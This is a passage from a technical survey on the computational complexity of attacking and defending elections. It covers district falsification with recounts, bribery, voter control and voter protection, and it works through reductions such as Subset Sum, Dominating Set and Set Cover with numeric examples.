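| Integer −3 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Integer 5 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Three balanced districts | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Smaller districts | 80 | 120 | 1 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 1 |

There are 481 votes, so p needs at least 161 to win. The attacker can reach this number only by choosing four districts with 40 voters each and moving every vote in them to p. The other 320 votes then have to split evenly between a and b. Otherwise, one of them would have at least 162 and beat p, because the attacker takes an even number of votes from both a and b in each chosen district.

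An even split means the integers of the chosen districts add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and −3 add up to zero, so the attacker falsifies the districts with these integers and one balanced district. This takes 80 votes from a and 80 from b, and p wins with 161 votes to 160 each for a and b. If the attacker falsifies all four integer districts instead, b wins with 180 votes. There are only three balanced districts, so the attacker has to falsify at least one integer district.

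This construction needs large vote counts, as do the three-candidate elections for group deletion. Elkind and colleagues use a different reduction, with many candidates, to show that the attack is also NP-hard when the input lists every ballot.

### Weighted districts and Sub-Subset Sum

When the defender can order recounts, the attacker's problem under plurality over districts is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the districts are weighted, even with three candidates. Elkind and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Sub-Subset Sum, in which the attacker chooses ℓ integers and the defender looks for a non-empty subset of them that sums to zero.

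Each integer x becomes a district of weight 3|x|. Candidate b wins it if x is positive, and p wins it if x is negative. There is also one large district that b wins. The attacker can swap the results of b and p in any of these districts. The attacker's budget is k_a = ℓ + 1, and the defender's is k_d = ℓ. For the integers 3, 5, −2 and −8 with ℓ = 3, the districts are as follows.

| District | Weight | True winner | Winner after a swap |
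|---|---|---|---|
| Integer 3 | 9 | b | p |
| Integer 5 | 15 | b | p |
| Integer −2 | 6 | p | b |
| Integer −8 | 24 | p | b |
| Large | 57 | b | p |

Three more districts, which the attacker cannot falsify, bring the true totals to 113 for a, 112 for p and 111 for b.

Suppose the attacker swaps the large district and three integer districts. The defender has to recount the large district, because otherwise p wins easily. At most two recounts remain, so at least one integer district stays falsified. Let T be the sum of the integers whose districts stay falsified. Then p has 112 + 3T, b has 111 − 3T, and a still has 113. If T is positive, p has at least 115, and if T is negative, b has at least 114, so a wins only if T = 0.

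| Integers attacked | Still falsified | a | b | p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and −2 | 3 | 113 | 102 | 121 | p |
| 3, 5 and −2 | −2 | 113 | 117 | 106 | b |
| 3, 5 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 113 | 108 | 115 | p |
| 3, 5 and −8 | 3, 5 and −8 | 113 | 111 | 112 | a |

No selection from 3, 5 and −2 adds up to zero, so the first attack keeps a from winning. The defender could still elect b, but prefers p, who has one more unit of true weight. The attack on 3, 5 and −8 fails because the defender can leave all three districts falsified and recount only the large district.

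If every choice of ℓ integers contains a subset that sums to zero, the defender can stop any attack. An attack that skips the large district and targets ℓ + 1 integer districts fails in the same way. If the attacker gives a district to candidate a, the defender can recount all the others, and a still wins.

The proof relies on a district's whole weight going to one candidate. If the same election used plurality over voters, the attacker could move some of a district's votes and leave the rest. In the failed attack, moving 3 of the 24 votes in the −8 district from p to b would leave the defender with no selection that cancels out, and p would win.

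In the 2019 version, Elkind and colleagues show that the attacker's problem under plurality over voters is in Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard. They think the problem is plausibly Σ₂ᵖ-hard but do not prove it. They also leave open whether the result for weighted districts still holds when the attacker can change every vote in every district.

### Districts of equal weight

When all districts have the same weight, the defender can find the best recounts quickly. Suppose the defender wants candidate a to win with exactly r districts, using at most k_d recounts. Each falsified district goes either to its true winner, which takes one recount, or to its reported winner, which takes none. Every other candidate can have at most r districts, or r − 1 if the tie-breaking order places that candidate ahead of a. Finding the assignment that needs the fewest recounts is a minimum-cost flow problem, which has fast algorithms,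 and the defender can try every value of r.

Elkind and colleagues reach the same result by treating each district as a single voter in a bribery problem that Faliszewski had already solved. With unequal weights, the defender's problem is NP-complete even for three candidates. One recount can then move a large weight between two candidates, and the defender may again need to reach an exact sum.

The same method finds the best attack on districts of equal weight when there are no recounts. With recounts, the problem becomes NP-complete, so the difficulty comes from the defender. The next table gives Elkind and colleagues' results for all three ways of counting.

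| Problem | Over voters | Districts of equal weight | Weighted districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recounts | NP-complete | In P | NP-complete |
| Attack, no recounts | NP-complete | In P | NP-complete |
| Attack with recounts | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

### Attacks that only help the chosen candidate

The attacks in the 12-district example and in the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness proof take votes from p. Local officials may find instructions to do this hard to follow, so Elkind and colleagues also study *regular* attacks, which move votes only to p or, under plurality over districts, only make p the winner of a district.

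It is easy to check whether a regular attack succeeds. No rival of p gains from the attack, so a candidate with less true support than p still trails p after any recount. The defender therefore only has to find one better candidate who can overtake p, because the defender will prefer whoever then wins to p. For each better candidate c, the defender sorts the falsified districts by how much a recount would improve c's position against p and recounts the first k_d. If p still wins after each of these recounts, the attack succeeds.

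This puts regular attacks in NP. They are NP-complete under plurality over voters, because the attack in the Subset Sum reduction only moves votes to p. Any proof that the unrestricted attack is Σ₂ᵖ-complete must therefore use attacks that give votes to other candidates.

For weighted districts, the same restriction brings the attack from Σ₂ᵖ-complete down to P. The attacker can plan it as follows.

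1. Start with an empty list of required districts.
2. Add the heaviest other districts that p can take, until the attack uses the whole budget.
3. Use the sorted recounts to check the attack. If it succeeds, stop.
4. Otherwise, some better candidate c can still overtake p. Add to the required list the heaviest district that p can take from c and that is not yet on it, then return to step 2.

If step 4 finds no such district, or if the required districts already use the whole budget, no regular attack works. The method is correct because any successful attack that includes the required districts must take at least one more district from c, and replacing that district with a heavier one from c never makes the attack worse. Each round adds a district to the list, so there are at most k_a + 1 rounds.

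Choosing the best recounts remains hard even after a regular attack. By sorting, the defender can always secure a winner with at least half the true support of the best candidate that recounts could elect. Elkind and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP, even with three candidates.

### Small recount budgets

In *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections*, Gowda, Misra and Patel (2020) ask whether small budgets make these problems easier. They prove that choosing recounts under plurality over voters is W[2]-hard in the defender's budget k_d, by reduction from Dominating Set, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph such that every other vertex neighbours at least one of them.

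As in the Dominating Set election for group deletion, each vertex becomes both a district and a rival candidate. Each district has one vote for its own rival and one for each neighbour's rival. Here the attacker has falsified these votes, which in the true count all go to a minor candidate, a different one for each district. The true winner is w. One more district, which the attacker has not falsified, brings w and every rival to n votes in the falsified count, where n is the number of vertices. Ties go to the rivals first, then to w, then to the minor candidates.

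For four vertices in a row, the falsified count is as follows.

| District | w | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 | Rival 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertex 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertex 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All five candidates tie, so one of the rivals wins. No recount can give w more votes, so every rival has to lose at least one for w to win. Recounting districts 2 and 3 leaves the rivals with 3, 2, 2 and 3 votes and gives two minor candidates 3 each, so w wins with 4. If the defender recounts districts 1 and 2 instead, rival 4 still has 4 votes and wins the tie. In general, k recounts can make w win exactly when some k vertices form a dominating set.

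The attacker in this election has falsified one district for every vertex. If only a few districts are falsified, the defender can try every subset of them. Ten falsified districts give at most 1,024 subsets to try.

For weighted districts, Gowda and colleagues prove that choosing recounts is W[1]-hard in k_d. They reduce from Multicolored Clique, the W[1]-complete problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices have k colours. Recounting a district that represents an edge takes weight from a rival but gives it to another candidate, who then threatens w. Stopping that candidate requires another recount, which helps a third candidate. This continues until the candidates that represent the edge's two endpoints need to be stopped.

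The defender must start this process for at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the budget of 2k + 5k(k − 1)/2 allows those edges to have only k endpoints in total, so the endpoints must form a clique. The proof needs districts of different weights, since the flow method solves the case of equal weights.

### Small attack budgets

The attack problem is W[1]-hard in the attacker's budget k_a, even when the defender's budget k_d is 0, both under plurality over voters and for weighted districts. For weighted districts, Gowda and colleagues reuse their recount elections but swap the true and falsified counts, which makes choosing districts to attack as hard as choosing districts to recount.

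The reduction for plurality over voters is again from Multicolored Clique. Each vertex gets one district and each edge gets two, one for each direction. All these districts have the same number of voters, p starts with no votes, and k_a is k². There is one challenger for each colour and one for each ordered pair of colours. Each challenger starts with as many votes as p can gain and wins ties against p, so p can win only if every challenger loses at least one vote. The attacker therefore needs one vertex district for each colour and one edge district for each ordered pair of colours, or k + k(k − 1) = k² districts in all.

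Another candidate for each vertex is meant to ensure that the chosen edges connect the chosen vertices. But these candidates' votes in an edge district depend only on the vertex where the directed edge starts. The attack therefore succeeds if each chosen vertex has a neighbour of each other colour, even if the chosen vertices are not adjacent to one another. For k = 3, a cycle of six vertices coloured 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 is a counterexample. It contains no triangle, but the attack succeeds because every vertex has a neighbour of each of the other two colours.

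The theorem is still true, and a reduction from Dominating Set gives a short proof. Each of the n vertices again becomes a rival and a district, and k_a = k. Every vertex district now has n voters. One votes for the vertex's own rival, one for each neighbour's rival, and the rest for minor candidates who get one vote each. Another district, which the attacker cannot falsify, brings every rival's total to kn votes. Candidate p has no votes and loses every tie with a rival.

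The attacker can give p at most kn votes, by moving every vote in k vertex districts to p. A rival who loses no votes still has kn and beats p, because p loses ties. So p can win exactly when the k attacked vertices form a dominating set. For the four vertices in a row with k = 2, each rival starts with 8 votes. Falsifying districts 2 and 3 gives p 8 votes and leaves the rivals with 7, 6, 6 and 7, so p wins. Falsifying districts 1 and 2 also gives p 8 votes, but rival 4 still has 8 and wins the tie.

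This reduction proves the stronger result that the attack is W[2]-hard in k_a, with no defender and with small vote counts.

Both problems are fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of voters. With n voters, at most 2n candidates have any votes in the true or falsified count, so the number of possible falsified counts depends only on n. An algorithm can try them all and check every set of recounts. This algorithm is of little practical use because even a single polling station usually has hundreds of voters.

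The number of districts is a more useful parameter for the defender, because with 20 districts there are only about a million sets of recounts to try. The attacker also has to choose how to change the votes in each district. Gowda and colleagues leave open whether the attacker's problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of districts.

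## Bribery and voter control, with and without protected voters

In the recount model, falsifying one district can change thousands of votes. In the older bribery and control problems, the attacker picks voters one at a time, and no defender protects them or restores their ballots.

### Weights and prices

Faliszewski and colleagues ask whether a briber can make a chosen candidate p win, or tie for first place, by changing at most k_a ballots. Under plurality, the briber can repeatedly pay a supporter of a current winner to vote for p. If A has 7 votes, B has 6 and p has 2, three bribes leave each candidate with 5.

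This method can fail if voters have weights, as shareholders do. Suppose A has two voters of weight 4, B has one of weight 5 and p has one of weight 2. Bribing one of A's voters makes p win with 6 against B's 5 and A's 4. Bribing B's heavier voter instead leaves p with 7 against A's 8. Voters may also charge different prices. Faliszewski and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for weights alone or prices alone. It tries each useful limit r on the rivals' final scores. For each r, it bribes the heaviest or cheapest supporters of every rival above r until the rival's score is at most r, then buys any further votes that p needs.

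Bribery is NP-complete even for two candidates when voters have both weights and prices. The proof reduces from Partition, which asks whether a list of integers can be split into two parts with equal sums. Each integer becomes the weight and the price of one voter, all voters support p's rival, and the budget is half the total. For the integers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the budget is 11, and the briber can buy the voters of weight 3 and 8 for an 11–11 tie. In general, p can tie only if some of the integers add up to exactly half the total. The hardness depends on large integers, because dynamic programming solves the problem quickly if either the weights or the prices are small.

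For scoring rules with a fixed number m of candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues classify every case.

| Voters have | Complexity of bribery |
|---|---|
| Neither weights nor prices | In P |
| Prices only | In P |
| Weights only | In P if α₂ = … = α_m, otherwise NP-complete |
| Weights and prices | NP-complete |

The condition in the third row holds only for plurality and rules equivalent to it. With three candidates and weighted voters, bribery is therefore easy under plurality but NP-complete under Borda and veto. The hardness proof reduces from manipulation, where a given group of weighted voters wants p to win. In the bribery election, these voters initially rank p last, and each weighs at least twice as much as any voter outside the group, so the briber never does better by bribing an outsider.

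Prices are easier to handle than weights because a voter's price no longer matters once the briber has paid it, while the voter's weight still affects the count. With m candidates there are only m! possible rankings, so for priced voters the briber only has to decide how many voters of each ranking to buy, cheapest first, and how many to assign to each new ranking. With n voters, this gives at most n^(2·m!) plans, or n¹² for three candidates. For voters with neither weights nor prices, an integer programme with (m!)² variables improves on this enumeration and makes bribery fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

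### Small budgets and many candidates

W[1]- and W[2]-hardness in the number of bribed voters therefore requires elections with many candidates. Approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates, gives a simple example. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that bribery is NP-complete under this rule by reducing from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. That reduction does not show hardness for small budgets, because k triples can cover only 3k elements, so the instance is small whenever k is. The same construction works for Set Cover, where the sets can have any size.

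A reduction from Set Cover shows that bribery is W[2]-hard in k_a. Given t sets and a limit of k, create one voter for each set, who approves its elements. Add voters who each approve a single element until every element has t + 1 approvals, and add t − k voters who approve only p. Bribing k_a = k voters can raise p to at most t approvals, so every element must lose at least one. Bribing a voter who approves a single element is no better than bribing one whose set contains that element. The bribery therefore succeeds exactly when some k sets cover every element.

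For the sets {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, c} and {b} with k = 2, every element starts with 5 approvals and p starts with 2. Bribing the voters for {a, b} and {c, d} to approve only p brings all five candidates to 4. Bribing the voters for {a, b} and {a, c} instead leaves d with 5, so d wins.

Bui and colleagues use Set Cover in a similar way for adding voters. There are no registered voters, and each set becomes a voter the attacker can add, who approves p and every element outside the set. The candidate p then leads an element only if that element belongs to at least one added voter's set. For deleting voters, all candidates start with equal scores, and each set becomes a voter who approves only its elements. Deleting that voter lowers the scores of exactly those elements. Both reductions preserve the solution size, so both forms of control are W[2]-hard in the number of voters added or deleted.

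### Adding voters under the amendment procedure

Parliaments often vote on proposals, or candidates, in a fixed order called an agenda. Under the amendment procedure, the first two candidates on the agenda face each other in a pairwise vote, the winner faces the third, and so on, with ties going to the later candidate. In the more general h-amendment procedure, the candidate at the front eliminates the next h candidates if it beats all of them, and otherwise drops out.

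*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) proves that, for every fixed h, deciding whether adding at most k voters can make a given candidate p the h-amendment winner is W[2]-hard when the parameter is k plus the number of registered voters. This holds even if p is last on the agenda.

For h = 1, the reduction starts from Set Cover with limit k. The candidates are p, the current winner q, and one candidate for each element. The agenda puts q first, then the elements, then p. There are k + 3 registered voters:

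- k + 1 rank q first, then the elements in agenda order, then p;
- one ranks p first, then the elements, then q;
- one ranks the elements first, then p, then q.

For each set, the attacker can add one voter, who ranks the elements outside the set first, then p, q and the elements of the set. The four sets above give these possible new ballots:

| Set | Ballot |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | c, d, p, q, a, b |
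| {c, d} | a, b, p, q, c, d |
| {a, c} | b, d, p, q, a, c |
| {b} | a, c, d, p, q, b |

With k = 2, there are five registered voters. If the attacker adds the voters for {a, b} and {c, d}, q beats every element 4–3 and then loses to p 4–3. If the attacker adds the voters for {a, b} and {a, c}, q beats a, b and c but loses to d 4–3, and d then beats p 6–1.

For p to win, q must first eliminate every element, because each element beats p and all later elements whichever k voters the attacker adds. Then p must at least tie with q, which takes at least k − 1 new voters. If an element belongs to none of the added sets, all the new voters rank it above q, so it gets at least k + 1 votes to q's k + 1 and eliminates q. If k added sets cover every element, q gets at least k + 2 of the 2k + 3 votes against each element, and p beats q by k + 2 to k + 1. For larger h, Yang replaces each element with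 h candidates who appear consecutively and in the same order on every ballot.

### The pattern across voting rules

Under h-amendment, the first candidate on the agenda wins exactly when they are the Condorcet winner. If p comes first, voter control is therefore the same problem as under the Condorcet rule. Yang cites earlier proofs that adding voters to make p the Condorcet winner is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of added voters plus the number of registered voters.

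A reduction from Set Cover that uses a smaller election shows that the same problem is W[2]-hard. The election has k − 1 registered voters, who rank candidate z first, then p, then the elements. Each set has an unregistered voter, who ranks the elements outside the set first, then p, then the elements in the set, then z. To beat z, p needs all k new voters. With those voters added, p needs k of the 2k − 1 votes to beat an element. The registered voters supply k − 1, so at least one added set must contain the element. Therefore, p becomes the Condorcet winner exactly when the k added sets cover every element.

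Yang cites results showing that control by deleting voters under the Condorcet rule is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of deleted voters and W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of remaining voters. The W[2]-hardness proof was written for maximin, but it also applies to the Condorcet rule because the preferred candidate p can win the elections in the proof only by being the Condorcet winner. For Copeland, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* proves that bribery and constructive control by adding or deleting voters are NP-hard for every α.

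The complexity varies more among scoring rules. Under plurality, control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both in P. Under 3-approval, which gives a point to each voter's first three candidates, Bui and colleagues report that adding voters is in P but deleting them is NP-complete. For r-approval with r as part of the input, adding voters is W[2]-hard. The proof uses the reduction for approval voting, but lengthens the shorter ballots with extra candidates who each appear on only one ballot.

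Under the successive procedure, the winner is the first candidate on the agenda whom a majority of voters prefer to every later candidate. A Condorcet winner, who beats every other candidate head to head, can lose. With the ballots abcd, dabc and bcad, a is the Condorcet winner, but the agenda a, b, c, d elects b because only one voter ranks a above all the others. Yang shows that deleting voters to make a chosen candidate p win is W[2]-hard when p is last on the agenda, whether the parameter is the number of voters deleted or the number remaining. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates before p.

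Preventing p from winning is also hard under the amendment procedure when p is last, although it is easy under the Condorcet rule. Yang proves W[1]-hardness for adding voters and W[2]-hardness for deleting them. Both destructive problems are fixed-parameter tractable when h and the number of candidates before p are combined as the parameter. When the parameter is the total number of candidates, all four problems of adding or deleting voters are fixed-parameter tractable under both procedures.

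### Settling for more voters than necessary

An attacker with budget to spare may not need the smallest possible set of voters. For approval voting, Bui and colleagues find a set of voters to add or delete whose size is within a factor of O(log m) of the minimum, where m is the number of candidates. They write the problem as a covering programme, with one condition for each rival who is at least level with the attacker's preferred candidate, p. For p to overtake such a rival c, the attacker must add enough voters who approve p but not c. The reductions from Set Cover also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on a logarithmic factor unless P = NP.

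The problem under approval voting can therefore be approximated, even though it very likely has no FPT algorithm for a small budget. Under the Condorcet rule, neither adding nor deleting voters can be approximated in polynomial time unless P = NP. Under plurality, the hard problems concern candidates. Deleting every rival makes p win and uses at most about m times as many deletions as necessary. Bui and colleagues show that an algorithm with an approximation factor much better than m^(1/4) would refute a conjecture about dense hypergraphs.

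### Bribing for a coalition in parliament

*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies proportional elections in which each voter chooses one party. The attacker wants a coalition to reach a given share of the seats, and may also want one party to hold a minimum share within the coalition. Bribery is in P for both aims, whether or not prices differ, and so are adding and deleting voters. Without an electoral threshold, a vote for any party in the coalition has the same effect on the coalition's share, so the algorithms only have to divide votes among the favoured party, its partners and the opposition.

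When the price of a bribe depends on how far the briber moves parties up a voter's ranking, bribery is in P without an electoral threshold and NP-hard with one. The hardness proof uses a collection of four-element sets in which each element belongs to three sets. Each set becomes a coalition party that needs four votes to enter parliament. Each element becomes a voter whom the briber can afford to move only to one of the three parties whose sets contain that element. An equally large group of voters always supports the opposition. To win half the counted votes, the coalition therefore needs the vote of every element's voter, with exactly four votes going to each coalition party that receives any. This is possible exactly when some of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

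Adding or deleting parties is harder. Barr and colleagues show that without a threshold, deleting coalition parties or adding opposition parties cannot increase the coalition's share. All other versions they study are W[1]- or W[2]-hard in the number of parties added or deleted.

### Protecting voters before the briber acts

*Protecting Election from Bribery* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2018) adds a defender who pays to protect some voters before the attacker bribes any. *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (Chen, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) gives the proofs. Each voter has a weight, a price for protection and a price for a bribe. The defender spends at most k_d on protection, and the attacker then spends at most k_a on bribing unprotected voters. The problem is to decide whether the defender can choose which voters to protect so that no bribery succeeds.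 If all prices are 1, the budgets limit how many voters each side can protect or bribe, as before, with each voter as a group of one. A tie now counts as a success for the defender.

The next table shows the results for scoring rules when the number of candidates is fixed and at least three. The two entries with an asterisk in the second row do not cover plurality.

| Voters have | Constructive bribery, no defender | Defence against constructive bribery | Defence against destructive bribery |
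|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and prices | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Weights only | NP-complete* | coNP-hard* | In P |
| Prices only | In P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Prices only, the same for protection and bribes | In P | In P | In P |
| Neither | In P | In P | In P |

The coNP-hardness follows from the hardness of bribery, since when k_d = 0 the defence succeeds exactly when the bribery fails. It is open whether the constructive problem with weights only is also in coNP.

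In the fourth row, among voters with the same ranking, the cheapest are always the best to protect and to bribe, so an algorithm can try every number of voters to protect for each ranking. When the price of protecting a voter differs from the price of bribing them, the voters who are cheap to bribe may be expensive to protect, and the defender's problem becomes NP-complete even with two candidates.

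Chen and colleagues' published proof of this last result contains an error. They reduce from the problem of splitting 2n integers into two sets of n with the same sum, and wrongly conclude that the defender must protect n voters. The integers 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 have no such split, but in the resulting election the defender can afford to protect two of the voters corresponding to the 5s. The attacker then needs at least 101 to bribe three of the other voters and has only 98.

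The proof is a reduction from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of N positive integers add up to a target T. Let P be larger than each of these integers.

- For each integer x, there is a voter for w who costs x to protect and P − x to bribe.
- Another N voters for w cost P to bribe and T + 1 to protect.
- The rival has one voter, and k_d = T.

The attacker needs N bribes. If the defender protects integers that add up to s, the cheapest N bribes cost N·P − Σ + s, where Σ is the sum of all the integers. The attacker's budget is k_a = N·P − Σ + T − 1, so the defence works only if s is at least T. The defender can afford at most T, so s must equal T.

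For the integers 3, 5 and 6, with T = 8 and P = 10, the attacker has a budget of 23.

| Protected integers | Cost of protection | Cheapest three bribes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 + 5 + 4 = 16 | Succeeds |
| 6 | 6 | 7 + 5 + 10 = 22 | Succeeds |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 | Fails |

When voters also have weights, even finding the best bribery against a given defence is a hard knapsack problem. Chen and colleagues reduce from a two-player version in which one player removes items before the other packs a knapsack. Caprara and colleagues had proved that version Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Each item becomes a voter whose weight equals their bribe price, and the defender must protect voters so that the attacker cannot buy more than a given weight within the attacker's budget.

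### Why defence can be hard without weights or prices

Defence against constructive bribery under r-approval is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every fixed r ≥ 4 when the number of candidates is unbounded, even if all weights and prices are 1. Chen and colleagues prove this for r = 4 by reducing from a matching problem, whose hardness they derive from a theorem of McLoughlin.

The matching problem has 3n elements and two collections of three-element sets, called red and blue triples. No two red triples overlap. A perfect matching is a set of triples that together contain every element exactly once. The task is to decide whether there are t red triples that cannot be completed to a perfect matching by adding only blue triples.

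Let R be the number of red triples. The construction works as follows.

1. Each element becomes a candidate. There are also the current winner w, the attacker's candidate p and many minor candidates.
2. Each red triple becomes one voter, who approves its three elements and w.
3. Each blue triple becomes R − t + 1 identical voters, who approve its three elements and a minor candidate.
4. Filler voters, who each approve one of the main candidates and three minor ones, adjust the totals.
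5. The budgets are k_d = R − t and k_a = n.

Let z be a large base score. The totals are chosen so that the attacker has no votes to waste.

| Candidate | Starting score | Votes to lose if p reaches z + n |
|---|---|---|
| Each element | z + n | 1 |
| w | z + n + t − 1 | t |
| p | z | – |

Suppose some t red triples cannot be completed to a perfect matching. The defender protects the voters for all the other red triples, which uses the whole budget. With n bribes, p can reach at most z + n, so the elements and w must lose at least 3n + t votes in total. A bribe takes at most four votes from them if the voter is red, three if blue and one if filler. Only t red voters are unprotected, so n bribes can take at most

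4t + 3(n − t) = 3n + t votes.

The attacker must therefore bribe all t of these red voters and n − t blue voters, and each element must lose exactly one vote. The triples of the bribed voters would then form a perfect matching, which is impossible, so the defence works.

Now suppose every choice of t red triples can be completed to a perfect matching. Whichever R − t voters the defender protects, at least t red voters and at least one voter for every blue triple remain unprotected. The attacker takes t unprotected red voters, completes their triples to a perfect matching, and bribes one voter for each of its n triples. Every bribed voter switches to p and three minor candidates. The elements and w fall to z + n − 1 and p rises to z + n, so p wins.

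Chen and colleagues list some constructive cases with weights or prices as merely Σ₂ᵖ-hard, but their general membership proof implies that all of them are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Defending against destructive bribery under r-approval with any number of candidates is NP-complete with weights only or with prices only, for every fixed r ≥ 3. They leave open the destructive case with neither weights nor prices.

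### Protecting voters and protecting polling stations

Protecting voters follows the same order of play as guarding polling stations, and the two problems also share the same structure when the attacker is destructive and prices are unit. The attacker best helps a rival c by bribing voters to rank c first and w last, and can therefore sort the unprotected voters by how much bribing each one would narrow w's lead over c. The search tree for optimal defence works here too, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k_a and k_d together, even if voters have weights.

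When there are three candidates and the numbers are large, guarding stations is NP-complete, whereas protecting weighted voters against destructive bribery is in P. Each voter has one of only six rankings, and among voters with the same ranking it is always best to protect the heaviest first. A station combines many ballots, so a candidate's leads over the two rivals can vary independently from station to station, and there may be no best order in which to guard the stations.

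With two candidates, guarding stations is computationally easy because every station costs one unit to attack or guard. In this setting, a station's lead acts like a voter's weight. But if voters have weights and separate prices for bribery and protection, defence is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even with two candidates.
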